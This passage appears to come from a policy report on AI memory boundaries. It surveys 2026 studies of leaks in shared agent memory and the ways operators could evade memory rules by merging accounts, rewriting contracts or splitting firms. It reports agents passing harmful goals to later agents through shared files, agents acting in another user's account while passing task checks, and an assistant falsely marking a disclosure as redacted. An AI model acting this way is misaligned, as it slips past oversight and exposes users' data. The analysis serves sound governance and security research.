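In *FedSkillGit*, a paper from October 2026, Lan, Li and colleagues had ten clients improve a shared skill document without uploading their raw records. The shared document beat having each client learn only from its own data in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, by 1.6 to 10.1 points and by 4.3 on average. It usually came within a point of a system trained on all the clients' data in one place. In the test with the largest gain, Gemini 3 Flash scored 79.2% with no skill document, 77.2% with one learned from a single client's data and 87.3% with the shared one,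 so two of the 10.1 points only made up for the harm done by learning from a single client.

*Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) comes closest to a proper control. It compares ten agents that share a memory with one agent that answers ten times as many questions as each of them. The ten agents reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each, while the lone agent needed 500. Sharing therefore saved each agent time but did not reduce the total amount of practice. If this holds generally, extra people matter only because they bring extra experience, and a system could learn as much from one engineer running ten agents as from ten engineers. But the lone agent worked through the same questions as the other ten, so its experience was just as varied. One person's experience may be narrower than a group's. In the firm of 2,000, the buyer could talk to her assistant for years without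 mentioning a router, so pooling could still teach it things it would not learn from her.

### What happens as the pool grows

In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) filled a common store with successful attempts by about 35 agents based on different models. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, access to the store raised the average success rate from 47% to 55%, and to 64% when a trained program chose which attempts to show. On WebArena, which tests web browsing, the rate rose from 18% to 20%, or about two more of the 88 test tasks.

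Kim and colleagues then repeated the test with 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the store, keeping the mix of contributors the same. On ALFWorld, success rose with every increase in size. On WebArena, it dipped at 50% before recovering, perhaps because the half-sized store contained many attempts that looked relevant but too few that were. The experiment did not vary the number of contributors, but there is some evidence that variety matters too. Three contributors supplied 98.6% of the ALFWorld store, yet nearly a third of what agents retrieved came from the other 31 contributors.

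*Federation over Text* (2026) finds that performance improves as more agents take part, but each additional agent also brings its own experience. Lan and colleagues tested up to 100 clients but report only how many rounds the skill document took to stop improving (five with ten clients, nine with 100), not how well it worked by then. None of these experiments measures success with hundreds or thousands of contributors, the scale at which a team, a large firm and a supplier would start to differ.

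The gain may also depend on how good the model already is. In *SkillsVote*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a skill library from past attempts at one set of terminal tasks and tested it on another, Terminal-Bench 2.0. The library added 7.8 points for GPT-5.2, 5.8 for GPT-5.4 mini and 1.4 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had less room to improve because it scored 79.8% without the library, but the library also removed a smaller share of its failures (7%, compared with 16% for GPT-5.2). A library of 10,000 public skills lowered GPT-5.5's score by 1.7 points.

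Without any library, GPT-5.5 scored 29 points higher than GPT-5.2, although it also ran at a higher effort setting. On this benchmark, newer models improved scores much more than stored experience did. Someone who wants to slow AI therefore has a reason to regulate training before memory. This reason may apply less to facts that no model could learn in training, such as when a particular supplier stops taking orders.

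### A simple model of coverage

Since nobody has measured large pools directly, it helps to work out what one would expect. Suppose each user has met a given problem with probability p, independently of the others, and one user's experience is enough to teach the whole pool. A pool of n users then knows about the problem with probability

C(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each user has a 1% chance of having encountered a problem, a pool of 10 users has about a 10% chance of including someone who has. With 100 users the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is nearly 100%. These figures depend heavily on how common the problem is.

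| Chance that one person has met the problem | Team of 50 | Firm of 2,000 | Supplier with a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 18% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.005% | 0.2% | 63% |

The Mind2Web results fit this picture fairly well. If sharing helps only with websites the user has no experience of, the 4.10-point gain should fall to about 2 points when users know half the websites and to zero when they know all of them. Hu and colleagues measured gains of 1.30 and −0.13 points.

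If one person in 100 has met a problem, about 460 employees are enough for a 99% chance that at least one of them has met it. A rule that keeps memory within each organization would therefore hardly restrict the firm of 2,000 on such problems, but a firm of five would have only a 5% chance.

The large firm would be at a disadvantage on rare problems. Each one seldom recurs, but there may be many of them. If problems that one person in 10,000 has met made up a tenth of the firm's work, its own pool would cover 18% of that tenth and a supplier's pool nearly all of it. Access to the supplier's pool would then help with about 8% of the firm's work. If that help raised the success rate on those tasks by four percentage points, as on unfamiliar websites in Mind2Web, the firm's overall success rate would rise by only about a third of a point. It would rise by much more if the missing lesson were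 like the router fix, without which the task usually fails.

### Where the model goes wrong

Colleagues' problems are correlated because they use the same software and deal with the same suppliers. Suppose a problem occurs in only one firm in ten, and each employee there has a 10% chance of meeting it. The average across all firms is still 1%. But in an affected firm, a team of 50 is almost certain to include someone who has met the problem, and the other firms have no use for the lesson. This clustering makes small pools more useful than the model predicts, and pooling between firms less useful. Pooling between firms becomes more useful when a firm takes up something new, such as selling an unfamiliar router, because only outsiders have any experience of it.

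Not everyone who meets a problem solves it. If only one in 20 do, a user's 1% chance of meeting the problem becomes a 0.05% chance of solving it, and the firm's chance of having the lesson falls from nearly 100% to 63%. The assistant then has to find the lesson among everything else in the store. On MemoryCode, Hu and colleagues compared two shared memories, one that the system could edit and one that only grew. The edited memory gave better results every time, though it ended with 1 to 40 entries and the other with more than 460.

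Some lessons can only be learned from many cases. If one router fix works for 60% of customers and another for 50%, the customer-service system would have to try each on about 400 people to be reasonably sure which was better. A large deployment could do that in a day, while a small shop might never have enough customers. For lessons like this, adding more users' experience to the pool can keep helping long after the first user has had the problem.

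The model is most misleading about discoveries, because it assumes that few people will need a solution to a problem that few people have met. A faster way to train an AI model is useful in every later training run, even if only one agent ever finds it. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making such a discovery, 12 agents would have about a 0.1% chance between them, while Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents would have a 95% chance. So the boundary could matter far more for AI research than for ordering pumps, but none of these experiments tests agents on AI research.

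### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would vary the number of people and the amount of experience separately. Researchers could recruit 50 volunteers from each of 20 firms and collect 100 tasks from each volunteer. They could then build one memory from the complete records of 100 volunteers and another from ten tasks by each of the 1,000, so that both contained 10,000 tasks. To separate the effect of pooling from that of repetition, they could build a third memory from agents that attempted one volunteer's 100 tasks 100 times each. The same program would have to write all three memories, and the researchers would test them on tasks the volunteers brought later.

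If all three memories worked equally well, only the amount of practice would matter, and a cap on stored experience could do everything a boundary between people does. If the memory from 1,000 people worked best, the number of people would also matter, and a boundary would restrict that while a cap would not.

To compare the organization with wider units, the researchers would also need to build two memories of equal size, one from 50 people in a single firm and one from 50 people spread across all 20 firms. If the single firm's memory did as well on that firm's later tasks, a large firm would lose little under a rule that limits memory to the organization, and the rule would do little to slow its assistant's improvement. The researchers should repeat the whole comparison with the strongest model available and include some AI research tasks, where a single discovery could be worth more than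 thousands of ordinary lessons.

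## Whether memory boundaries hold in working systems

A rule that confines AI memory to one user, organization or deployment assumes that software can keep that memory from being used elsewhere. Engineers mostly do this by keeping separate memory stores, filtering search results, or telling the model what to withhold. Tests published in 2026 suggest that these methods differ considerably in how often they fail and how easily an inspector could notice a failure.

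### Separate stores, filters and instructions

The firm of 2,000 could stop the engineer from seeing the buyer's notes by using separate stores, each with its own key, or by filtering the notes out before the model reads anything. It could also put everyone's notes in the model's context and tell the model who may know what.

An inspector can check separate stores by listing them and seeing which keys open each one. A filter is harder to check because every note needs a correct label and the filter has to run on every path the software uses to read notes. An instruction to keep a secret is the hardest to check because the model has already read the secret, and whether it gets out depends on the model's judgement in each reply.

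Lin and colleagues write the requirement for a filter as a formula. Let R(q, p, M) be the notes that a search q returns to a reader p from the memory M, and let scope(m) be the set of people who may currently read the note m. Then for every q and p,

R(q, p, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : p ∈ scope(m)}.

Under the formula, a search may return only notes that the reader is allowed to see. This covers stored notes but not what a model writes from them, so Lin and colleagues ask for a separate check before a system releases a summary.

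Some products combine these methods. The Microsoft design that Johnson and colleagues describe has a strict filter inside the search index, so other users' private notes never become candidates for retrieval. But the filter depends on the language model's labels being correct.

Separation can also fail in software beneath the application. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) describes a 2023 ChatGPT fault in which a cancelled request left one user's data in a shared database connection, and the next user of that connection received it. Names, billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers leaked for nine hours, although the application's own code was correct.

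Agents may also share information outside memory. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals, and the agents saved those goals in memory for later agents to pursue. When the researchers disabled the memory, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. Separate memories therefore isolate agents only if the agents share no other files.

### Groups of agents inside one tenant

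In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial memory service called MemClaw. Three of the five researchers work at Caura.ai, and the team built both the service and ArgusFleet, the program that tested it. They set up four groups of six agents within a single tenant. One agent in each group stored two secrets, one for its group and one only for itself. All 24 agents then looked for all eight secrets, for a total of 192 probes. The agent was entitled to the secret in 28 probes and not in the other 164.

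Search returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden probes (44%) and missed it in 4 of the 28 permitted ones. The searches used a key that gave access to the whole tenant, and specified the agent's group only as a filter, which the service partly applied. A group filter could not have blocked 20 of the forbidden probes, because they came from agents in the owner's own group. Even if all 20 returned the secret, at least 52 other probes returned a secret to an agent in a different group.

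An agent that knows a record's identifier can also fetch it without searching. Margalit and colleagues tested this with keys that belonged to individual agents, and an agent with no right to read other groups' records was able to fetch one. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code that returned the record checked only whether the record belonged to the right tenant. The operator fixed this the next day. In new tests, none of 36 forbidden fetches succeeded, and all 36 fetches by agents with permission to read across groups still worked. Margalit and colleagues don't report repeating the search test, so the fix may not have changed the 44%.

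Another of their experiments seems to contradict that figure. An agent stored 40 facts for its group, and two agents from outside the group searched once for each fact. None of these 80 searches found the fact, whereas 117 of 120 searches by group members did. Margalit and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. A search returns at most 20 records, and group members missed a fact three times because similar ones ranked above it. Such crowding might explain a few of the outsiders' 80 failed searches, but hardly all of them.

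The study also provides little evidence about isolation between tenants, the boundary a supplier's business customers would care about most. Margalit and colleagues expect the service to reject every request from one tenant for another's records, but they ran all their tests from one tenant and never tried such a request.

Another product, AgentMemory, had a problem similar to MemClaw's missing check. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that AgentMemory failed a test of isolation between users. According to a later fault report, one of its search routes left out the filter that should have kept agents' memories apart.

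### Searching everybody's notes together

Lin and colleagues also describe MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues that traces leaks between users to pooled retrieval, in which one search covers everyone's memories. The search looks for similar text, and the most similar note may belong to another user. In experiments with synthetic users, the researchers could block these leaks by splitting the memory store, filtering on the owner's name, or checking the owner of each result before the model saw it.

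*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often searching a pooled memory returns the wrong person's notes. The researchers put 763 logins from 99 simulated users in one memory and searched it on behalf of one user at a time. For 84.7% of the apps that the users' tasks required, the top five results included someone else's login. The figure ranged from 29% to almost 100% across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, and only splitting the memory by user brought it to zero.

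Agents that saw another person's login rarely used it. An agent based on a DeepSeek model was given two sets of 60 tasks with differently worded notes, and it used another person's login in none of the tasks in one set and three in the other. Misuse became common only when So and colleagues removed the user's own login and presented someone else's as hers. Seven models then used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each. An operator that checked only whether tasks succeeded could miss this misuse, because 29 runs passed the official check while using another user's account.

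Rewording each note to name the login's owner reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. Notes that named the wrong owner brought most of the misuse back, so this fix, like a filter, depends on correct labels.

Given these results, a pooled memory with careful labels might nearly always comply with a rule that only forbids acting in someone else's account. The per-user rule forbids any influence on later behaviour, and it is much harder to show that a note in the model's context had no influence.

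### Leaving the decision to the model

*GateMem* tests assistants that must decide for themselves what to reveal. Its 91 simulated conversations are set in medical, office, education and household settings and average 13 people and 223 turns each. People state facts, correct them, change who may know them and ask the assistant to forget them. At each of the 2,218 checkpoints, someone asks a question. The assistant is given the asker's identity and the access rules, but is not told what the question is meant to test.

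The benchmark combines the results in one score,

U × (1 − A) × (1 − F).

U is the share of legitimate questions that the assistant answers fully and correctly. A is the share of access tests that end in a violation. F is the share of deletion tests in which the assistant recovers deleted information or otherwise responds as if it remembered it. An assistant scores zero if it reveals everything or refuses everything.

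The table gives percentages for GPT-5.4. With full history, the model had the whole conversation in its context. With policy-aware search, it received only selected passages, and the search took into account who was asking and what the rules allowed.

| Setting and method | Legitimate questions answered | Access violations | Deletion failures | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full history | 91.4 | 10.4 | 2.3 | 80.1 |
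| Medical, policy-aware search | 37.1 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 31.8 |
| Office, full history | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 | 56.5 |
| Office, policy-aware search | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 | 57.0 |

In the office setting, policy-aware search prevented many violations but somewhat reduced usefulness. In the medical setting, it prevented no violations and left more than half of the legitimate questions without a proper answer.

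*GateMem* counts any reply to a forbidden question as a violation unless it is a refusal or a redacted answer, so some violations disclose nothing. A real office would probably also see fewer violations than one in three, because many of the access questions are designed to get the assistant to say too much. But those questions are realistic. In the medical tests with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, violations often followed indirect questions or confusion between patients rather than blunt requests for a secret. In one example, an assistant labeled its answer as redacted but still confirmed which kind of medical record a patient had.

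Better models may not solve this quickly. In the medical setting with full history, violations fell from 24.0% for GPT-4o mini to 19.8% for GPT-5 mini and 10.4% for GPT-5.4. In the office setting, the same three models had violation rates of 41.5%, 32.2% and 33.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better there, at 19.3%, but a supplier whose system broke access rules that often under pressure would still lose customers.

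### Mistakes that spread without a breach

Colleagues can spoil one another's results even when everyone has a right to the shared memory. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent how many patients there were last year and explains that she means the past 12 months. The agent stores her definition. When another user later asks the same question about the calendar year, the agent gives the number for the past 12 months.

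Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions like this, each sensible in its original setting. They paired each one with up to three later tasks that the GPT-4o agent could complete correctly without it, and ran each pair three times. The stored convention changed the result in 60% and 71% of runs on two hospital databases, and in 57% of runs in a simulated Slack workspace. These figures measure how readily the agent carried a convention over to another user, but not how often colleagues' habits conflict, because the researchers chose conventions that would clash with the tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make this mistake less often.

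The mistakes can be hard to notice. On one of the hospital databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked like any other answer, and the other 2% produced no answer.

Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by having a language model remove personal conventions from each interaction before the agent stored it. This cut contamination in the Slack workspace from 57% to 6%. On the hospital databases, contamination fell only from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33%, because the memory there also held program code. For example, the cleaning removed the sentence about 12 months but left the code that counted the months. Conventions about how to carry out a task remained most often, because they shaped the whole program and were not contained in any single line.

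A procedure can contain one person's preference, which is a problem for rules that share procedures and confine preferences. ShareMem stores preferences separately, but that does not help if a buyer's habit of excluding cancelled orders has become a step in the shared method for counting orders.

MemClaw shows that correcting mistakes can fail too, even though a shared memory should make it easier. The service rejects a new note that closely resembles an existing one before checking whether the two contradict each other. If the buyer's supplier moved its deadline, "Supplier's order deadline is Wednesday noon" would differ from the old note by one word, and the service might reject it as a duplicate. In a test with contradictory notes, MemClaw rejected 206 of 400, partly because the test program wrote notes that were too alike. In all 90 cases where it accepted both notes in a pair, the newer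 one replaced the older.

### Which of these faults can be fixed

One objection is that new products have faults and their makers repair them. Margalit and colleagues describe the gap in direct fetching as one of the "fixable, well-localised defects" that their tests can find, and the repair only added a check that search already had. MemLeak reports several ways to stop leaks from pooled retrieval. Banks keep millions of customers' balances in shared databases, and customers rarely see each other's, so a filter can be reliable.

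The reply is convincing for stores and filters. A missing check has a definite place in the code, and once somebody adds it, it works every time. The hard part is finding where checks are missing. MemClaw's documentation already specified which agents could read across groups, but the code didn't enforce this until its makers tested it. Every new way to search, export or summarize notes needs the same check. With separate stores, a programmer who forgets a check does less damage, because the software doesn't hold the key to anybody else's notes.

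The reply is less convincing when the boundary depends on a model's judgement, because there is no line of code to correct, and a model that handles a thousand awkward questions well may mishandle the next. These studies do not show that models could never become reliable enough. But to find out whether they had, an inspector would need to test thousands of conversations, and repeat the tests each time the operator changed the model.

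Better code would not remove the problem of applying every source's restrictions to a summary that combines many sources. MemClaw can keep track of the sources. It traced all 50 chains of four related records back to the right writers, although the test program had labelled each record with the one before it. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, which makes a memory unreadable when someone deletes any source its writer could see. When a model summarized whole conversations, deleting 1% of the turns made 73% of the memories derived from them unreadable. When it summarized four turns at a time, the figure was 3.8%. A system that treated withdrawn permissions as strictly would presumably lose about as much. The firm could keep its summaries short or accept that many of them would become unreadable.

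### What each unit would depend on

An organization rule is the easiest to check if each organization has its own store. MemClaw's leaks between groups would not break such a rule, because all the groups belonged to one tenant, but they could still show payroll notes to the wrong employee. Being a separate tenant does not guarantee a separate store, since a supplier may keep all its tenants' records in one database and filter them by customer. A drafter could require separate stores. A supplier with 10,000 business customers could manage this, and the inspector could then test whether each customer's key opens any of the other stores.

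Separate stores could also enforce the per-user rule, even for a million people, because a store can be as small as a file. Microsoft already keeps each user's Copilot memories in that person's mailbox. The method works less well for an agent that serves a whole team, because it needs to open several people's stores during one task. Their notes may then all be in its context at once, and only the model's judgement would keep them apart.

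Under the narrow reading of the deployment rule, each application keeps its own memory, so an operator has to maintain boundaries within its own systems. Such boundaries failed in MemClaw and among the supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that METR investigated. Operators have less reason to maintain them, because they own both sides and no customer will complain if the planning system reads the assistant's notes. Even if a drafter required a separate store for each application, the applications would still share the firm's documents, and agents could leave notes there.

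Operators can apply some rules about what may cross a boundary with ordinary code. Such code can count contributors or add noise to a total, and an inspector can read it. Other rules usually require a language model, because they involve sorting notes into procedures and preferences or judging whether a piece of information suits its context. The results from *GateMem* and from Yang and colleagues are most discouraging for these rules.

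How much a leak matters depends on the purpose of the rule. When the rule is meant to protect privacy, a single leak, such as one employee learning of another's dialysis, does harm even if the filter worked 10,000 times before. A rule meant to slow AI improvement can still work with far more leaks, because an assistant that accidentally sees 1% of other users' notes will hardly get better at its work. The exception is a rare discovery, such as a faster way to train a model, which would matter even if it leaked only once. For ordinary lessons, occasional faults would matter much less than an operator pooling memory on purpose.

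## How a memory rule could be gamed by restructuring deployments

An operator can pool its users' experience without breaking a memory rule by rearranging its accounts, contracts or companies so that the sharing happens inside the boundary. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this sort of conduct "avoision" because it lies between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. The paper studies the European Union's AI Act. Complying with the Act may cost up to €400,000 for some systems, which gives firms a reason to escape its rules, and fines of up to 7% of global revenue give them a reason to do so lawfully.

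*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes moving functions across organizational boundaries as a rational response to regulation in a competitive market. A drafter should therefore expect such moves from ordinary companies as well as dishonest ones.

### Merging accounts, firms and clients

A per-user rule gives operators a reason to make many people look like one user. The firm of 2,000 could send every employee's requests through a single service account and name a manager as its user. The assistant could then learn from all 2,000, unless the law attributed each request to the employee who typed it.

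Under an organization rule, firms would have to merge to pool an AI's memory, but none would have to take over another. Fifty hospitals could each buy 2% of a new company that runs one assistant for all of them. If the assistant works for the new company, the rule would let it pool what it learns at all fifty. The merger could also turn a service for outside customers into an internal tool. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) warns that the ambiguous scope of American and European rules could let internal systems escape intended oversight.

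Under the narrow reading of the deployment rule, an operator would merge applications instead. It could put its assistant and its planning system behind one login and call them both "operations support".

None of these changes would matter under a flow rule that forbids one person's experience from influencing the service other people get. But a cap of 50 contributors would also encourage merging if it counted accounts instead of people, since 2,000 people sharing one account would count as one contributor.

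A supplier can get the effect of a merger by rewriting its contracts. Suppose a payroll bureau lets 300 client firms use its AI payroll software. If it sells them finished payrolls instead, the software works for the bureau, and the organization rule lets it learn from all 300. Specifying that an assistant works for whoever chooses the task would hardly help, because the bureau now chooses the tasks. The bureau also becomes the operator under the deployment rule. Under the per-user rule, its clerks make the requests, so the software's memory for each clerk may cover every client that clerk handles. Only the flow rule gives the same result under both arrangements.

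Yew and colleagues expect firms to swap roles in the opposite direction under the AI Act, which puts most duties on a system's provider rather than its deployer. They cite a precedent from data protection law, where Microsoft argued that a school was responsible for informing students about their data. Under a memory rule, suppliers would want the role that Microsoft declined.

### Splitting to stay under a cap

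A size cap, by contrast, rewards splitting. If the law capped each memory at 5,000 people, a company of 20,000 could form four subsidiaries. The cap would have worked if the four exchanged nothing, but if their assistants wrote one another a monthly "manual", the company would be divided only on paper. An operator could similarly split one application into 30 to stay under a per-deployment limit, or open more accounts to stay under a per-user limit.

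Extra accounts are easy to create. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three rival AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. The average of about 670 exchanges per account would have fit within a limit of 1,000 exchanges per account. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Anthropic connected the accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and technical details of the requests, but an operator that had split up its own users would have no reason to look for such links.

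Economists have studied a similar problem in scheduling. *On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* considers users who share a machine that runs the shortest jobs first. The machine can measure a job's length but can't identify its owner, so users may gain by merging or splitting their jobs. The paper proves that no system of payments can prevent both. Moulin (2008), in *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness*, instead orders the jobs by lottery. Each job's chance of going last is proportional to its length, and the machine repeats the draw for the remaining jobs. Under this rule, nobody can shorten their average wait by merging or splitting.

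Something similar applies to memory. Let b(n) be the burden that a rule places on a memory built from n conversations. An operator gains nothing by merging or splitting memories only if, for all m and n,

b(m + n) = b(m) + b(n).

In practice this means a fixed burden per conversation, such as a levy of one cent. But 200 firms would pay the same whether they shared one memory or kept 200 separate ones, so the levy would give them no reason to keep their memories separate. A rule against pooling has to put a heavier burden on shared memory, which gives operators a reason to disguise it as 200 small memories or as the memory of a single user.

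### Moving the memory or renaming it

An operator could also keep its memory in a store run by someone else. Mozilla.ai, a company backed by the foundation behind the Firefox browser, describes such a store in *cq exchange*. An agent can save what it learns in its user's private space and search a public collection called the Global Commons. For now, only Mozilla.ai adds to the Commons, but it is building a way for outsiders to contribute. It is also building private spaces for organizations.

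Mozilla.ai wants to stop agents from repeating one another's mistakes, but an operator with a different aim could use a store like this to claim that its own system keeps nothing. The per-user, organization and deployment rules all restrict what "a system keeps", so each would need to cover memory that someone else keeps for the system. A flow rule would apply wherever the memory was stored, provided it covered influence by any route.

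A memory can still be useful after it is moved. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), from the memory company Memco, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each built a store of written rules from feedback on their work. Each model then did better with the other's store than with no memory.

Renaming the memory is even easier. A firm can have employees copy the assistant's notes into the staff handbook and call them documentation. A software company can put them in a product update. Ma and colleagues' SkillClaw system already works much like this. It revises the shared skills each night and sends them to every user's agent, without anyone curating them. If each of the eight users' agents in their trial counted as a separate deployment, an inspector might see only that eight deployments had installed the same update.

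The remaining label is "training data for the next model". A legislature might let each new model learn from everyone, expecting new models to arrive a few times a year. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a much faster cycle at Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of its Composer model, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it, all in about five hours. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code. For Tab, its model for suggesting code, Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. If each version counts as a new model, a company could update its model with data from all its users every few hours and still comply with the rule.

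Relabelling can also go the other way. Yew and colleagues suggest that firms might steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it so they can argue that they have not substantially modified it. An operator could choose between storing experience in notes and training it into weights to avoid whichever the law restricts.

The per-user, organization and deployment rules could close these routes by also covering handbooks, updates and new models that carry lessons from interactions. Each rule would then depend less on its boundary and more on tracing where a lesson came from, as a flow rule does.

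### A consultancy with 200 clients

A hypothetical consultancy provides an AI assistant to 200 client firms. At each client, 100 people each have five conversations a day with it, so the assistant has 20,000 users and 100,000 conversations a day. Each client has its own contract and configured application. The consultancy wants one memory for all users.

| Rule | Most people who may share a memory now | What the consultancy could change | Most people afterwards |
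|---|---|---|---|
| Per user, if the account holder counts as the user | 1 | Send all requests through one account in a partner's name | 20,000 |
| Per user, if the law traces each request to a person | 1 | The same | 1 |
| Organization | 100 | Rewrite the contracts so that the assistant works for the consultancy | 20,000 |
| Organization, with a cap of 5,000 people | 100 | Also divide the business into four companies that exchange AI-written manuals | 5,000 on paper, 20,000 in effect |
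| Deployment, narrow reading | 100 | Replace the 200 applications with one that loads each client's settings | 20,000 |
| Deployment, wide reading | 20,000 | Nothing | 20,000 |
| Flow rule: no client's conversations may influence another client's service | 100 | Any of the above | 100 |

Under the wide reading, the consultancy can keep a single memory from the start, unless the law counts each client as the operator of its own application. In that case there would be 100 memories, and the consultancy would have to rewrite its contracts, as it would under the organization rule.

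These changes could greatly expand what the assistant's memory covers. Under the simple coverage model, if one person in 10,000 has met a given problem, a memory from one client has about a 1% chance of covering it, while a memory from all 200 clients has about an 86% chance. Yet the same people would still be having the same conversations, and most would notice only that the assistant had improved.

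The clients are the main obstacle. Competitors might refuse to sign the new contract, even for a discount. But many small clients would probably accept, because each would get the lessons of 199 other firms in exchange for its own.

### Why labels offer little protection

The argument below is this reference's own analysis.

1. Rules based on the user, organization or deployment restrict experience according to a label, such as whose account it came through or which company the assistant works for.
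2. An operator can often change the label while the same people's experience continues to reach the same instances.
3. Such a rule therefore prevents pooling only when relabelling costs the operator more than pooling is worth to it.
4. A rule that specifies which people's experience may affect which instances gives the same answer before and after relabelling.
5. But web pages, software updates and new models carry some experience from almost everyone to almost every instance. The rule would forbid most of them unless it allowed influence below some amount, after some delay or with human review.
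6. An operator can then arrange its memory to stay just inside that threshold.

The second step is weakest for a per-user rule that traces each request to a person, because the person behind a request is harder to change than the company or application. A consultancy can rewrite 200 contracts, but it can't turn 20,000 people into one. It could have its consultants ask all the questions, but that would change how everyone works, and each consultant could handle only a limited number of clients.

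The third step depends on how much money is at stake. Suppose restructuring costs the consultancy $400,000 in legal fees and software, and pooling saves each user one minute per working day. At $50 an hour, the time saved is worth about $4.2 million a year to the clients. If the consultancy could charge them a tenth of this, it would recover its costs in about a year. A consultancy with 20 clients would need almost ten years, even if its smaller pool saved each user as much time.

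The sixth step exposes a standard problem with thresholds, though it may seem to leave a flow rule no better off than the other rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold draws a sharp line, and recommends thresholds that are easy to update. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls it "governance misspecification" when a rule's measurable stand-in no longer tracks the rule's purpose.

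An operator can relabel its memory without giving anything up, but to stay below a limit on total influence it has to pool less. The limit has to cover notes, updates and training together, or the operator would divide its lessons among them. It also has to count each person's accounts together. An operator could still keep its most valuable lessons and discard the rest, so the limit would reduce capability less than it reduced the amount pooled.

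A required delay is easier to check than a limit on the amount learned, but its effect depends on the kind of lesson. If the customer-service system could use only lessons at least 30 days old, it would stay a month behind but learn as fast as before. A delay matters more where each lesson helps an AI find the next, as in AI research. A system that updates every five hours can go through about 1,750 rounds of improvement in a year, compared with 12 if each round must wait 30 days. But an operator could use each wait to run many experiments in parallel and improve the system more in each round.

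Human review is the easiest of the three to satisfy on paper. Yew and colleagues describe a similar tactic under the AI Act, in which a firm adds a human "veneer" so it can argue that its system is no longer autonomous. Under a memory rule, that person would be an employee who routinely clicks "approve" with little actual review.

### Higher costs and tests of intent

The best reply to this argument is that imperfect rules still change behaviour. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) discusses why firms don't exploit gaps between rules more often, and cites earlier work by Victor Fleischer that lists legal, professional, ethical and political constraints as well as the cost of making deals. The consultancy would face several of these. Its lawyers might refuse to approve a sham, its clients might worry about their secrets, and the clients' customers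 might read about the scheme in a newspaper.

The reply is strong when the aim is privacy. The people whose information the consultancy wants to pool can refuse or complain, and an organization rule gives them a legal reason to do so. It is weaker when the aim is to slow AI improvement, because the clients benefit from a better assistant. In the consultancy example, the costs of restructuring would also deter the firm with 20 clients but not the one with 200, which has the larger pool. Anthropic might not have to restructure at all to pool what its 30,000 internal agents learn.

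Another reply is that the law can consider a firm's motives, whatever labels the firm uses. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that scholars who judge regulatory arbitrage should consider what the decision-makers intended and whether they reasonably believed that they deserved the favourable treatment. Tax authorities have long asked similar questions. Under such a test, a regulator could disregard an account that 2,000 people share if the firm's only reason for sharing it was to avoid the memory rule. Internal messages stating that purpose would settle many cases.

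However, restructuring often has a legitimate purpose too. The consultancy could truthfully say that one application is cheaper to run and easier to test than 200, and the hospitals could say that a joint company gets them a better price. An intent test works well against a shell company with no staff, but less well against an arrangement the firm might have chosen anyway.

A legislature could avoid this problem by presuming intent. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues presumes that any unauthorized AI development above its limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove it. A memory rule could likewise presume that companies whose assistants exchange lessons are one unit, unless they prove otherwise. That would cover the four companies that send one another manuals. But to apply the presumption, an inspector would have to show that lessons passed between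 the companies, so the organization rule would depend on evidence about flows.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A developer would find it hard to escape such duties by renaming a product. But this approach suits record-keeping requirements better than memory boundaries, because a boundary drawn around a developer would allow all its users to share one memory.

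### What an inspector would have to see

To enforce a per-user rule, an inspector needs to know which person started each request. This requires sign-in records, evidence linking accounts with the same owner, and the chain of agents between the person and the system that did the work. In the consultancy example, the inspector could compare the number of accounts with the number of people on the clients' payrolls. This would easily reveal one account shared by 20,000 people, but not a login shared by three. The inspector would also learn who had asked the assistant for help and how often, which many employees would consider private.

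Under an organization rule, the inspector needs contracts and ownership records as well as the memory stores. The Atlantic Council, writing about export controls on advanced AI, recommends regulating subsidiaries, resellers and investors together. It would extend ownership disclosure so that AI resellers and their business customers also have to name their ultimate owners. Those disclosures would help identify four consultancies with the same owner, but not four with different owners that exchanged manuals.

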